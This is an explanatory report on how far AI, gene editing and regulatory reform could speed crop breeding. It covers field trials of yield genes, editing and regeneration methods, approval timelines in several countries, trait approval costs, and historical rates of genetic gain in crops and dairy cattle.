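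In one of the largest searches for yield genes, published by Simmons and colleagues in 2021, the seed company Corteva tested 1,671 genes from 47 species in maize, measuring yield and traits such as water use. Khaipho-Burch and colleagues report that 22 genes, about 1%, did well enough in a first trial to justify more work, and that only one of those then produced the kind of gain the company wanted. Chance can easily produce that many candidates. If a company tested 1,671 genes that had no effect and kept any that beat the control by a margin that luck produces one time in forty, it would keep about 42.

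The successful gene was zmm28, which maize already has but normally switches on only after the plant has six full leaves. Corteva's scientists inserted an extra copy that is active from an earlier stage. *Overexpression of zmm28 increases maize grain yield in the field* (Wu, Lawit and colleagues, 2019) reports that they made 52 versions, each with the copy at a different place in the plant's DNA, and chose two for large trials. From 2014 to 2017, they compared 48 hybrids with and without the extra copy at 58 locations, in more than 2,400 replications. The two versions yielded more than their controls at 79% and 78% of the locations. Khaipho-Burch and colleagues put the average gain at about 2%.

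ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, reported a yield gain of 8–10% in *Increase in Maize Yield Results from Overexpression of Single Gene* (2019), much more than Wu and colleagues had found. The mistake may have come from two measures of photosynthesis in their study, which increased by 8% and 9%.

In later trials, maize with zmm28 made the extra protein but did not yield significantly more. Corteva had combined the gene with two herbicide-tolerance traits and applied to import the maize into the European Union. The European Food Safety Authority's experts reviewed the trials, which had four plots of each type at each of 12 North American sites, in *Assessment of genetically modified maize DP202216 × NK603 × DAS‐40278‐9 (application GMFF‐2022‐6232)* (Casacuberta, Barro and colleagues, 2025). The result is weak evidence against the gene, because a trial with 48 plots per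 type and the noise assumed above would detect a true 2% gain only about one time in six.

Changing a gene can have a large, reliable effect on a plant without raising its yield. Wheat has three copies of GW2, a gene that limits grain size. Simmonds, Crane and colleagues disabled all three (*Increased grain weight conferred by GW2 mutations in wheat does not translate*, 2026). Over three years of trials in Norfolk, the grains were 21.3% heavier, but each plot produced 20.8% fewer of them, and yield fell by 4.6%. At six breeding companies' sites, the grains were about 18% heavier, but yield averaged 8.91 tonnes per hectare with or without the mutations.

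Results varied widely between sites. The mutant wheat yielded 9.6% less than the original at one company's site, a statistically significant loss, and up to 7.8% more at others. A researcher with data from only the best site could have believed that the mutations had nearly succeeded.

Sunflower's HaHB4 gene is a more encouraging case. *Field-grown transgenic wheat expressing the sunflower gene HaHB4 significantly outyields the wild type* reports on three wheat lines carrying the gene, tested in six field experiments, some without irrigation. One line yielded significantly more than the original variety, and the advantage did not vary significantly between environments. The developers registered that line. Because they picked the best of three, the gain measured in those first experiments was probably somewhat higher than the line's true gain.

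Khaipho-Burch and colleagues want researchers to meet five conditions before they claim that a gene raises yield:

- They should measure yield as farmers do, by the weight harvested from an area. Grain size is not enough, as GW2 shows.
- They should repeat the trial across plots, places and years.
- They should use modern varieties and normal planting densities. A gene that makes one plant outgrow its neighbours may do nothing for a whole field.
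- They should choose fair controls, including plants that went through the same laboratory process without receiving the gene.
- They should concentrate on genes that breeders might have missed.

Public networks could help provide the plots. Genomes to Fields, the project behind the maize prediction contests, runs trials at about 30 locations a year.

### What AI has designed so far

Even if breeders have used up the best natural variants, AI might improve on this record by proposing changes they could never have selected, such as new proteins. *From Prediction to Creation*, a review from June 2026, distinguishes predictive AI, which ranks the genetic variants that plants already have, from generative AI, which proposes new ones. Results from the zmm28 gene offer some support for looking beyond natural variants. Wu and colleagues think breeding had nearly exhausted the gene's natural variation,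 yet changing when it was active still raised yield, though by only 2%.

*Integrated Biotechnological and AI Innovations for Crop Improvement* (Li, An and colleagues, 2025), a *Nature* review from the group of Beijing gene-editing researcher Gao Caixia, proposes a system that combines AI with biotechnology. As the Chinese Academy of Sciences describes it in *Scientists Propose AI-Driven Biotech Model for Future Crop Breeding* (2025), a breeder would enter a goal, such as higher yield or better nutrition, and the AI would return a breeding plan based on data about genes, plants, weather and farming.

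Parts of such a system already exist. *AI-assisted crop improvement* lists models that predict how active a gene will be and how that activity would change with changes to its regulatory DNA, the stretches that control when and where the gene works. These predictions could save much trial and error. Corteva's scientists tried 13 combinations of regulatory DNA for zmm28 before choosing the one that raised yield most consistently without side effects.

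AI is also improving the editing tools. *Designing the Future Granary* (Yan, 2026) describes how Gao's team redesigned enzymes that change single letters of DNA, using models that predict which amino acid sequences would fold into a given protein shape. One new tool edits a narrower stretch of DNA, which should cause fewer unwanted changes. Another edits the DNA of mitochondria, the cell's energy producers, 14 times as efficiently as before.

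The table compares this work with other gene discoveries from Gao's group, their colleagues and Corteva.

| Work | Role of AI | Where researchers tested it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the effects of regulatory DNA | Makes the prediction | Mostly on computers | *AI-assisted crop improvement* |
| Better editing enzymes | Proposes changes to the protein | Laboratory | Yan |
| A rice immune receptor that recognises six variants of a fungal protein instead of three | None described | Tobacco leaves | Yan |
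| Rice and wheat that make coenzyme Q10, a nutrient sold as a supplement | None described | Whole plants | Yan |
| Maize with an extra copy of zmm28 | None described | 58 field locations over four years | Wu, Lawit and colleagues |

Only zmm28 has been shown to raise yield in trials at many sites, and Corteva found it by testing genes in fields. Researchers avoided waiting for plants to grow when they evolved the immune receptor. They put many versions of its gene into a fast-copying plant virus and let them evolve inside tobacco leaves, which took weeks. Researchers working on coenzyme Q10 compared 134 plant species to find which part of an enzyme to change. The compound is easy to test for because a chemist can measure it in a few grains. Neither trait needs hundreds of plots to show that it works, though breeders would have to check that the new crops yield as well as the old ones.

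For yield, better predictions would mainly reduce the number of genes that companies test. If AI raised the success rate from one gene in 1,671 to one in 100, a company would need to test about 17 times fewer candidates to find a success. That would save a lot of money but not many seasons, because companies can test candidates at the same time. The successful gene would still need about as many plots as it does now to confirm a 2% gain.

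*Advances and Applications of Genome Editing in Precision Crop Breeding*, a review from October 2026, likewise concludes that AI can narrow the search before testing but does not replace the tests. It says the models are limited partly because plant data are scarce and because they take little account of the environment. The neglect of environment is a serious problem for traits such as salt tolerance. According to *Physiological and Molecular Mechanisms of Saline–Alkali Stress Affecting Rice Growth*, rice plants often rank differently in pots or tanks than in fields, where salt is patchy and soil microbes affect the roots.

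Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated biotechnological and artificial intelligence innovations for plant improvement*, imagine a loop in which AI designs a change, gene editing makes it, drones measure the plants and the data improve the next design. They say this could shorten breeding cycles from years to months. That speed is realistic for traits that show in seedlings or leaves, but not for yield.

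### From an edited cell to a whole plant

Researchers usually edit single cells and then have to grow a whole plant from one of them, using hormones to make the cells form shoots and roots in a dish. This often takes months, and in some species it hardly works at all. The new plant may carry the edit on only one of its two chromosome copies, along with the genes for the editing tool, so breeders usually grow at least one more generation to get plants that have the edit on both copies and lack the tool's genes.

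CRISPR-Combo speeds up the regrowth of plants from edited cells. Ordinary methods often add growth genes to the cell, but CRISPR-Combo uses the editing tool to make the plant's own growth genes more active. Seed World's *CRISPR-Combo Speeds Gene-Edited Crop Regeneration* (2026) reports that researchers in Texas and Maryland and at the US Department of Agriculture improved regeneration in potato, citrus, strawberry and poplar. They first screened growth genes in roots grown from plant cuttings, so they didn't have to regenerate a whole plant for each test. The method could make editing practical in trees that have long been hard to edit, but edited citrus trees would still take years to fruit.

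Maize researchers have removed a different delay. They used to have to grow a crop to maturity before they could take cells from its embryos. The Boyce Thompson Institute's *Transforming the future by making maize bioengineering more accessible* describes a method that instead uses the rolled young leaves of seedlings about two weeks old.

Once regeneration works, editing can save years of crossing. Simmonds and colleagues bred their large-grained wheat by combining mutations from three plants and then repeatedly crossing the offspring back to a British variety. An editing tool could have changed all three copies of the gene directly in that variety.

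A breeder who edits a strong resistance gene in a wheat already on sale might need a year to regenerate plants and collect the first seed, one or two years to build up enough seed for plots, one season of trials, and two or three harvests to multiply seed for farmers. This rough estimate adds up to five to seven years, before any official approval, compared with about fourteen for a new Nebraska wheat.

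The same shortcut would poorly suit a gene that adds 2% to yield. In Germany, 2% is about 136 kilograms of wheat per hectare, and ordinary breeding adds that much in roughly two and a half years. By the time the edited wheat reached farmers, newer varieties without the edit would yield more. Breeders would do better to put such a gene into their newest lines, which then go through the usual trials.

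## How much time official approval adds

A breeder who edits a strong resistance gene in an existing wheat could have seed for farmers in five to seven years, not counting official approval. The time approval adds depends mainly on how the breeder changed the plant.

| Type of crop | What officials check | Evidence they need | Usual duration | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variety, Europe | Whether it is new, uniform and worth growing | Official field trials | 2–3 years | After the breeder's main trials, alongside seed multiplication |
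| Simple gene-edited crop, EU from July 2028 | How much of the DNA changed, and for what trait | DNA sequences, no field trials | About 3 months | Before the first field trial or before sale |
| Transgenic crop, most large markets | Safety for people, animals and the environment | Field trials, laboratory tests, often a feeding study | Several years | Partly alongside breeding; approval by importing countries often comes last |

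Edited and transgenic crops must also go through variety registration wherever ordinary varieties do.

### Registering an ordinary variety

In the EU, a company must get a new variety of wheat, maize or any other field crop onto an official list before it can sell the seed. Officials run the same two tests as in the United Kingdom. The test for distinctness, uniformity and stability, in which they record features such as the shape of the ear, normally takes two growing seasons. For the test of value, German officials grow winter wheat for three years and maize for two. Both tests run in the same seasons, so testing takes as long as the longer of the two. Vegetables need only the test for distinctness, uniformity and stability. Once one member state lists a variety, companies can sell it throughout the EU.

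For most crops, the United States does not require official tests before a variety is sold. Seed companies must label their seed accurately but decide for themselves when a variety is good enough to sell. Nebraska's breeders still put their best wheats through three years of regional and state trials before release.

Compulsory registration takes two or three years, but it adds less than that to the time needed to release a variety. A German company submits its wheat for official tests at roughly the stage when Nebraska's breeders enter theirs in regional trials. If Germany abolished its tests, careful companies would still want several seasons of data, because the ranking of varieties changes from year to year. They would save time mainly by not having to wait for fixed application dates, since missing one delays a variety by a whole year.

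Official tests would become a bigger obstacle if AI predictions improved. An American company with a model good enough to replace two seasons of trials could drop those seasons, while a European company would still have to wait for the official tests. A Chinese company with a new variety of rice, wheat, maize, soybean or cotton would also have to wait, because China requires at least two seasons of regional trials for those crops. If AI does shorten final testing, the evidence should appear first in countries like the United States.

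### Europe's new rules for edited crops

In July 2018, the EU's highest court ruled that the 2001 law on genetically modified organisms also covers gene-edited plants. The European Commission proposed lighter rules in July 2023, and the European Parliament and member states adopted them on 17 June 2026. The new rules apply only from 17 July 2028. By then, changing the law will have taken ten years from the court's ruling, nearly as long as it takes to breed a new wheat variety.

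The regulation, published by the Council of the European Union, creates a "category 1" for plants that breeders could also have produced by ordinary means. A plant made by editing belongs in this category if it meets these conditions:

- It has no more than 20 changes in each basic set of chromosomes.
- Each change replaces or inserts at most 20 letters of DNA, or deletes any number.
- No stretch of DNA that codes for a protein has more than three changes.
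- The changes are not meant to make the plant tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide.
- The plant contains no DNA from species that breeders cannot cross with it.

Inserting a gene from a plant that breeders can cross with the crop may also qualify, under slightly different conditions.

A breeder who wants to run a field trial sends the DNA evidence to a national authority, which has 30 working days to write a report. The European Commission and the other member states then have 20 days to object. If nobody does, the authority decides within another 10 working days, so the whole check takes about 11 weeks. After an objection, the Commission has 45 working days to draft a decision, which brings the total to about 18 weeks plus a committee vote. A company that wants to sell a plant without an earlier field trial in the EU applies instead to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA),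 which takes about 12 weeks plus a vote.

Breeders need this decision only once, because category 1 status passes to a plant's offspring. They can cross an approved edit into their newest lines without another check. This matters when the edit adds only a little yield and the variety carrying it will soon be out of date. The resulting varieties still go through registration, and their seed must carry the label "NGT-1".

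For the edited wheat with a resistance gene, the DNA check could take place while the breeder grows the first seed. The official variety trials could overlap with the two or three harvests needed to multiply seed, if the company is willing to multiply a variety that might fail. Approval would then add little or nothing to the five to seven years.

The rules favour some uses of AI over others. If an AI recommends switching off a gene, the resulting plant would usually fall into category 1. A plant with changes to the regulatory DNA around a gene might also qualify, because the limit of three changes doesn't apply there. But a protein redesigned by AI, with changes scattered along its whole length, would probably exceed that limit and put the plant in category 2, which remains under the older law with somewhat lighter requirements. The designs that go furthest beyond what breeders could achieve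 by crossing would therefore face the longest reviews.

Nobody can use the 11-week procedure yet. According to its *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, the European Commission plans to adopt detailed rules on the DNA evidence in early 2028, and EFSA will finish its guidance after that. Until July 2028, edited plants need the same approval as transgenic ones.

Some buyers may set their own conditions. GMP+ International's *New EU regulation on new genomic techniques adopted* reports that VLOG, a German body that certifies food as free of genetic engineering, plans to introduce requirements for edited crops in January 2028, six months before the EU's rules apply.

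### American rules after the court ruling

In 2020, the US Agriculture Department issued a rule that exempted from review some edited plants that breeders could have produced by ordinary crossing. A federal court in California struck down the whole rule on 2 December 2024. One reason, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*, was that the department had not analysed conflicting scientific evidence about this exemption. At least 99 plants that were already exempt kept their exemption.

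The department's plant health agency, APHIS, went back to its older procedures, restarting them one by one between January and March 2025 (APHIS, *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*). Under these procedures, review depends largely on whether the developer used a plant pest (Beveridge & Diamond, *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation*). Many developers do, because a bacterium that causes plant tumours is a standard tool for inserting genes. A developer who edits a plant without leaving pest DNA in it may need only a letter confirming that the rules don't cover the plant.

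The developer of a transgenic plant must ask APHIS to release it from regulation. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the agency reviews each new "transformation event", meaning each separate insertion of a gene. A company that inserts the same gene at a different place in the same crop's genome may therefore need another decision. The Food and Drug Administration also consults with developers about food safety, and the Environmental Protection Agency reviews plants that make their own pesticides.

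These reviews can take years. On 28 August 2026, APHIS announced that it had deregulated an American chestnut that tolerates blight, a fungal disease that killed billions of wild chestnuts in the last century (Bergeson, 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*). ISAAA's *USDA APHIS Deregulates Engineered American Chestnut for Blight Tolerance* (2026) reports that the tree, Darling 54, came from a college of the State University of New York. The college had applied around the start of 2020, so the decision took more than six years. Officials were not responsible for part of the delay, because it emerged in 2023 that researchers had been testing a different line from the one named in the application.

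The rules may soon change again. In May 2026, APHIS asked the public how it should regulate these crops. Its questions, which Bergeson & Campbell reproduce, cover the oversight of field trials, the effect on trade and the burden on small developers. A company that starts a ten-year breeding programme now doesn't know which rules will apply when the programme ends.

### England, China and India

England passed a law on edited plants in 2023, and the detailed rules took effect in November 2025. They cover plants whose changes could have come from traditional breeding. A developer must notify the government before a field trial. To sell the crop, the developer needs confirmation that it qualifies, which is given after advice from a scientific committee. Selling it for food or animal feed also requires a separate authorisation from the Food Standards Agency. New varieties still need two or more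 seasons of official trials before listing, which will usually take longer than these extra steps.

These rules do not cover the whole United Kingdom. According to Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), the new EU regulation falls within the scope of the Windsor Framework, the agreement that keeps Northern Ireland under some EU rules.

In January 2022, China issued a shorter approval procedure for edited plants without foreign DNA. A transgenic crop there goes through increasingly large trials before it gets a safety certificate, while a low-risk edited crop can apply for the certificate directly after the first small trials. The chairman of a Chinese seed company told Reuters that this could cut approval from about six years to one or two. China approved its first edited soybean in 2023 and its first edited wheat in 2024, but both crops still need ordinary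 variety approval before sale.

In 2022, India also exempted most gene-edited plants without foreign DNA from its rules for transgenic crops. In May 2025, its government announced two edited rice varieties, which researchers had begun developing in 2018. Both had gone through the same national trials as other new rice. By contrast, India has allowed farmers to grow only one transgenic crop commercially, an insect-resistant cotton it approved in 2002.

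### The cost of approving a transgenic trait

CropLife International, a trade association of pesticide and seed companies, paid for the two best-known surveys of what it takes to bring a transgenic trait to market. The consultancy Phillips McDougall carried out the first in 2011, and another consultancy, AgbioInvestor, repeated it in 2022. Both firms questioned the large companies that develop these traits.

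| | 2011 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $136 million | $115 million |
| Regulatory cost | $35 million (26%) | $43 million (38%) |
| Discovery to sale | 13.1 years | 16.5 years |
| Regulatory share of the time | About 37% | About 51% |

By these figures, regulatory work grew from about five years to more than eight, while all other work still took about eight. The companies have an interest in showing that regulation is expensive, and outsiders cannot check their accounts. Each survey also covers only a few traits, so one slow approval could raise its average considerably.

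Abolishing the reviews would save less than eight years, because part of the regulatory work runs alongside breeding. While one team crosses the new gene into commercial varieties, another can run the safety studies. For an application to the EU, these studies usually include field trials at eight or more sites, a comparison of the crop's nutrients with those of ordinary varieties, and a 90-day feeding study in rats. The company would want to run some of those field trials anyway to find out whether the trait works.

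The figures describe traits for crops such as maize and soybean, which companies sell worldwide and need approval for in many countries. A transgenic vegetable for one domestic market could cost far less, but a small public programme could hardly afford even a tenth of the $43 million. CSIS warns that complex and expensive regulation favours those who already have the money to deal with it.

### An edited tomato and a transgenic wheat

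Approval took very different lengths of time for a Japanese tomato and an Argentine wheat. Researchers edited one of the tomato's genes to remove a natural limit on its production of GABA, a compound that its developers say helps to lower blood pressure. The wheat, sold as HB4, carries HaHB4, the sunflower gene that increased yield in the field trials described earlier.

| Step | Edited tomato | Transgenic wheat |
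|---|---|---|
| Researchers publish evidence of what the gene does | 2015 | 2005 |
| Researchers publish results for the new crop | 2017 | 2019 |
| Home government accepts it | December 2020 | October 2020, if Brazil agrees |
| Largest foreign customer accepts it | Not needed | November 2021 |
| First sales | 2021 | 2022 |

The tomato took about six years to get from the gene study to sale, and the wheat took about seventeen. Approval explains only part of the difference. Chemists can measure GABA in a single fruit, but researchers needed many field experiments to learn how the wheat yields in dry conditions. The tomato's developers also started from an existing variety.

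The wait for Brazil is easier to measure. Brazil buys much of Argentina's exported wheat, so the Argentine government would not allow sales until Brazil approved imports of the flour. Farmers could buy the seed only in May 2022, 19 months after Argentina's scientists and officials accepted it. Better breeding or a better review process in Argentina would not have shortened that wait.

### Which delays AI could shorten

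AI could save the most time by helping breeders prepare documents. Under the new EU regulation, officials can take up to 30 working days to reject an incomplete request, and the breeder must then start again. Software that spotted a missing DNA sequence before submission could save up to six weeks. For plants in category 2, EFSA has six months to give its opinion, or four if the plant has certain useful traits such as higher yield or disease resistance, but it gets longer whenever it has to ask for more data.

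Approvals are commonly delayed. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has a nominal six months to assess a transgenic crop, but its opinion on Corteva's maize with the zmm28 gene came in 2025, about three years after the application. Much of the time in an assessment usually goes on EFSA's questions and the company's answers. AI could save months if it helped companies anticipate the questions.

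AI could also replace a few experiments. Developers already use computers to compare a new protein with known allergens, and better models of protein shape could make that comparison more reliable. The EU's rules for category 2 plants allow developers to use published research and computer analysis, and require further data on a hazard only where there is a specific reason to suspect a risk. However, AI can't shorten a 90-day feeding study if officials want one, and developers must still wait for a harvest before they can compare harvested grain.

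Suppose a transgenic trait takes 16.5 years to reach the market, and companies and officials spend two of those years writing and reading documents while no other work proceeds. If AI did this work instantly, the trait would take 14.5 years, a speed-up of 1.14 times. The two years are only an example, since the surveys do not measure this time separately.

If AI lets breeders produce far more edited plants, national authorities will receive more requests, each with a 30-day deadline, and officials may need AI to keep up. The European Commission already warns member states that they will need enough scientific experts and staff to meet these deadlines. Officials who use AI must also be able to defend their reasoning. The American court struck down the 2020 rule partly because the department had not dealt with conflicting evidence, and a judge could reject a hasty AI-assisted decision for the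 same reason.

Governments can save more time by changing what they review than by reviewing it faster. For simple edits, the EU is replacing a process that takes years with one that takes weeks, and China has removed several stages of trials. APHIS used to study the environmental impact of releasing a crop for each application, but now says the law does not require it to. None of these changes required AI. Whether they are wise depends on how much risk the old reviews prevented, which we can't judge from how long they took.

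Even when a government simplifies its own rules, exporters must still satisfy the governments of the countries they sell to. Osborne Clarke points out that the new EU rules also cover imported plants, so an edited soybean that needs no review in the United States will still need a European decision. For transgenic crops, approvals often come one after another, because China has traditionally accepted an import application only after the exporting country has approved the crop.

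Selling a new crop before importing countries approve it can be very expensive. The seed company Syngenta began selling an insect-resistant maize to American farmers for the 2011 season, before China had approved it. China started turning away American cargoes containing the maize in late 2013 and did not approve it until December 2014. Syngenta later agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle claims from farmers and grain companies who said they had lost sales.

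Public opposition can stop a crop that scientists have already cleared. An Indian government committee approved an insect-resistant aubergine in October 2009, but the environment minister blocked it four months later after heated public meetings. Paarlberg (2023), in *Sustainable Food and Farming*, argues that transgenic crops were unusually easy to block because opposition began before most farmers had tried them. Farmers were already growing the wheats and rices of the Green Revolution when critics attacked those crops, and the farmers refused to give them up.

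Paarlberg expects edited crops to spread more easily, since most contain no foreign DNA and governments will find them hard to detect. But activists opposed these crops too, almost from the start and before farmers had seen any benefit. An AI that produced a hundred new edited crops in a year might strengthen that opposition, especially if the first ones mainly helped seed companies.

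## Whether earlier faster methods raised yields faster

During the 20th century, breeders adopted faster methods such as winter nurseries, computers and DNA markers, and far more researchers worked on breeding. Yet American maize and wheat yields have kept rising by roughly the same number of kilograms a year. Researchers cannot yet attribute any clear acceleration in crops to genomic selection, but in dairy cattle it roughly doubled the rate of genetic gain within a few years.

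### Separating better genes from better farming

A farmer who harvests more than her grandfather did may have better seed, but she probably also uses more fertiliser and may have had better weather. To isolate the effect of genes, researchers grow varieties from different decades side by side and plot yield against year of release. If a 1980 hybrid yields 9 tonnes per hectare and a 2010 hybrid yields 11.4, the genetic gain is 80 kilograms per hectare per year.

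*Genetic gains in early maturing maize hybrids* calls such trials the least biased method, because all the varieties get the same weather and care. But the old varieties may not suit today's conditions. A wheat that resisted rust in 1980 may now catch it, which makes the newer wheats look more improved than they are. Moser (2026), in *Study: Reported crop yield gains from breeding may be overstated*, describes research on 849 wheats at 17 locations in four countries. Yields rose by 73 kilograms per hectare for each year of release, but only about half of that came from higher yield potential. The rest came from "maintenance breeding", which farmers need but which mostly prevents losses, by replacing varieties as diseases evolve and the climate shifts.

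Another method estimates the contribution of better genes by subtracting the effects of everything else from the rise in farm yields. *Climate and agronomy, not genetics, underpin recent maize yield gains* (Rizzo, Monzon and colleagues, 2022) used records from about 3,000 irrigated maize fields a year in Nebraska. From 2005 to 2018, yields there rose by 186 kilograms per hectare a year. Based on a crop growth model, a more favourable climate accounted for 89 kilograms of that. Changes in farming, mainly more nitrogen fertiliser and denser sowing, explained another 73. That left 24 kilograms, or 13% of the rise, for better genes.

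The 24-kilogram estimate of genetic gain may be too low, because farmers can sow more densely partly because newer hybrids tolerate crowding. But even if all the gain from denser sowing were attributed to genes, their share of the yield increase would rise only to 28%. *Physiological adaptive traits are a potential allele reservoir for maize genetic progress* used side-by-side trials in Europe to estimate genetic gain in maize at 101 kilograms a year, equal to 75% of the rise in farm yields. With estimates this far apart, a moderate effect of AI on breeding would be hard to detect from farm yields.

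Farm yields can stall while breeding keeps succeeding. In north-west Europe, average wheat yields have stayed at about 7.4 tonnes per hectare since the mid-1990s. *Agronomic management drives the wheat yield plateau in high-yielding environments* (Silva, Rijk and colleagues, 2026) examined Dutch data from 1994 to 2016. In the south-west of the Netherlands, genetic improvement added 81 kilograms a year in official trials and the climate added about 26, yet farm yields did not rise. Silva and colleagues attribute the difference to farm management, although they calculated its effect as the remainder after accounting for genetics and climate.

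### Steady kilograms and falling percentages

American maize yields grew by about 38.5 bushels per acre every 20 years between 1970 and 2021, according to Clancy, or about 120 kilograms per hectare a year. Because the increase stayed the same while yields rose, percentage growth fell. An extra 38.5 bushels is a 38.5% gain on a yield of 100 bushels, but only about 26% on a yield of 150.

Whether this counts as a slowdown depends on the measure. Economists usually define steady technological progress as growth by a constant percentage, and by that standard maize yield growth has slowed. The breeder's equation, however, gives gain in kilograms. A programme with the same selection intensity, accuracy, genetic spread and breeding cycle should add the same number of kilograms each year, so breeders would expect yields to rise in a straight line if their methods had not become more effective.

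Farmers also value many things that yield doesn't measure. In 2014, nearly 90% of American maize carried a gene that lets it tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate, which makes weeding cheaper without necessarily raising yields. Clancy cites an estimate that farmers will pay an extra $5–17 per acre for such a trait.

Total factor productivity, or output per unit of all inputs, captures some of these savings, but its growth has slowed too. It grew by 40–50% over each 20-year period in the earlier part of Clancy's data, which begin around 1970, and by 20–30% in the latest periods. That is a fall from roughly 1.9% a year to 1.1%. Two teams of economists who measure it differently both find the slowdown, though one finds that it began in the 1990s and the other in the 2000s. Worldwide, growth in farm productivity fell from 2% a year in the 2000s to 1.3% in the 2010s.

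### Far more research for the same growth

Yields kept rising in a straight line while spending on seed research rose sharply. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured research effort as public and private spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers, and compared it with the percentage growth in American yields over the following five years. The table shows the changes from 1969 to 2009 for research on seed alone. The last column is calculated from the other two.

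| Crop | Research effort | Yield growth per unit of research | Yearly percentage growth in yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 23 times higher | 52 times lower | 2.3 times lower |
| Soybean | 23 times higher | 19 times lower | 1.3 times higher |
| Cotton | 11 times higher | 3.8 times lower | 2.8 times higher |
| Wheat | 6 times higher | 12 times lower | 1.9 times lower |

Including research on pesticides and other crop protection makes the change smaller. By this broader measure, research effort on maize rose about fivefold, and cotton research became more productive. But in the other three crops, each unit of research still brought less yield growth than before.

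Alston and Pardey (2022) dispute the conclusion in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, arguing that farm research takes decades to have its full effect and that its results wear out, for example when a new strain of rust overcomes a resistance gene. If research must constantly replace what wears out, a fixed amount of research will eventually only maintain yields, even if researchers are as productive as ever.

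Allowing for the delay weakens the result for maize but does not remove it. With a 20-year lag, the change in yield growth between 1989 and 2009 would reflect the change in research between 1969 and 1989. If research effort increased at a steady rate, it grew nearly fivefold in that time, still far more than growth in yields.

Alston and Pardey also count new wheat varieties. American farmers began growing 20–30 new ones a year between 1985 and 2004 and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s, while the number of wheat-breeding scientists fluctuated around 200. By this measure breeders became more productive, but wheat yields kept rising in a straight line, so the extra varieties did not speed up yield growth. Some may have helped farmers by suiting local conditions or resisting new diseases.

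The breeder's equation may explain why so much extra research could achieve so little. In the rice programme of Cobb and colleagues, testing 23 times as many candidates and keeping the same ten would raise selection intensity from 2.67 to about 3.6, which would increase yearly gain by only 35%. However, companies spent much of their money on traits such as insect resistance rather than on testing more candidates.

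### Crop gains since genomic selection

The 23-fold increase in research might have achieved more if it had shortened the breeding cycle, which genomic selection now allows. A fair test would compare rates of genetic gain before and after breeders adopted genomic selection. The available rates are not reliable enough for that comparison, mainly because researchers measured them in different ways.

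*Gains in Grain Yield of Extra-Early Maize during Three Breeding Periods* gives an early rate for American maize. Topel (2026) reports on spring wheat in the northern United States in *Growing more bountiful wheat, year after year*, and *Physiological Basis of Genotypic Response to Management in Dryland Wheat* covers wheat further south. *Enhanced radiation use efficiency and grain filling rate* gives the rates for CIMMYT.

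| Crop | Varieties or years covered | Genetic gain per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize, United States | 1930s–1980s | 0.68% | *Gains in Grain Yield of Extra-Early Maize* |
| Commercial maize hybrids | 1963–2011 | 0.60–0.80% | Rizzo and colleagues |
| Irrigated maize, Nebraska | 2005–2018 | 0.17% | Rizzo and colleagues |
| Spring wheat, northern United States | About 60 years | 0.61%, slower recently | Topel |
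| Wheat, southern Great Plains | 2007–2016 | None detected | *Physiological Basis of Genotypic Response* |
| CIMMYT spring wheat | Trial series 16–30 | 0.55% | *Enhanced radiation use efficiency* |
| CIMMYT spring wheat | Trial series 27–34 | 1.63% | *Enhanced radiation use efficiency* |

The maize rates show no acceleration. Two of the teams that ran the side-by-side trials cited by Rizzo and colleagues even accept that gain may have been much smaller, or nil, over their last 20 years of releases. When biotechnology and DNA methods arrived, some researchers were far more hopeful, predicting that maize's yield potential would rise by 2–3.6% a year.

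CIMMYT's wheat seems to have improved three times as fast in the later trials, but part of the jump may not be real, because four of the trial series appear in both calculations and the two analyses used different statistical methods. Gholami, Wimmer and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of the Adoption of Genomic Selection Across Different Breeding Institutions*, cite another estimate for 2007–2016, which ranges from 0.93% a year in dry places to 3.8% in wet ones. They decline to credit genomic selection, because CIMMYT, where several of them worked, had begun exploring it seriously only around 2010 and was improving other parts of its programme at the same time.

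Direct experiments are more informative because researchers can compare the two ways of selecting in the same fields. *Empirical Comparison of Tropical Maize Hybrids Selected Through Genomic and Phenotypic Selections* (Beyene, Gowda and colleagues, 2019) describes such an experiment in Kenya. Field selection brought more gain where the maize had enough water, while genomic selection brought more under drought. The experiment didn't count the time breeders could save by skipping the first trial. In another CIMMYT project, breeders completed two cycles of genomic selection a year in maize, and their gains matched or exceeded those that other studies had reported for field selection.

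*Portability of genomic predictions trained on sparse factorial designs* tested genomic predictions in silage maize, which farmers harvest whole as cattle feed. After genomic selection, the next generation of hybrids yielded 1.5 tonnes more dry matter per hectare than the founding hybrids, or about 10%, close to what the model had predicted. They also flowered about two days later, had a lower feed value and yielded slightly less than commercial hybrids. Genomic selection can therefore raise yields in the field, but one cycle doesn't show whether a programme can sustain the gains.

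American sorghum may face a limit that faster selection cannot overcome. *Retrospective study in US commercial sorghum breeding* calls the yield improvement in one company's programme modest, and researchers often blame low investment. In *Understanding rates of genetic gain in sorghum*, Singh, Merchant and colleagues tested whether hybrids were instead near a limit on yield. They simulated about a billion combinations of plant, environment and management to estimate the most grain that sorghum can make from a given amount of water. In trials where the crop was not short of water at flowering, modern hybrids had already reached that limit. The University of Florida's account of the work, *How AI Is Changing Plant Breeding*, concludes that breeders need new sources of genetic diversity. However, the limit comes from a crop model, and Singh and colleagues still consider low investment a reasonable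 explanation.

### Why dairy cattle improved faster

Dairy breeders have the clearest evidence that prediction can speed up genetic gain. Because bulls give no milk, breeders used to mate young bulls to a sample of cows, wait for the daughters to grow up and produce milk, and only then use the bulls with the best daughters widely. This kept the generation interval, the average age of parents when their offspring are born, above five years. With genomic predictions, breeders can choose a bull while he is still young.

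The United States published its first official genomic evaluations in January 2009. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022) tracks net merit, an index of the lifetime profit farmers can expect from an animal's genes. Among Holstein bulls, net merit rose by $13 a year in 2000–04, by $40 a year in 2005–09, and by about $85 a year after that. The rate had already tripled between the first two periods, so some of the later acceleration might have happened anyway. But German Holsteins also improved more than twice as fast after 2010, mostly because breeders used younger bulls.

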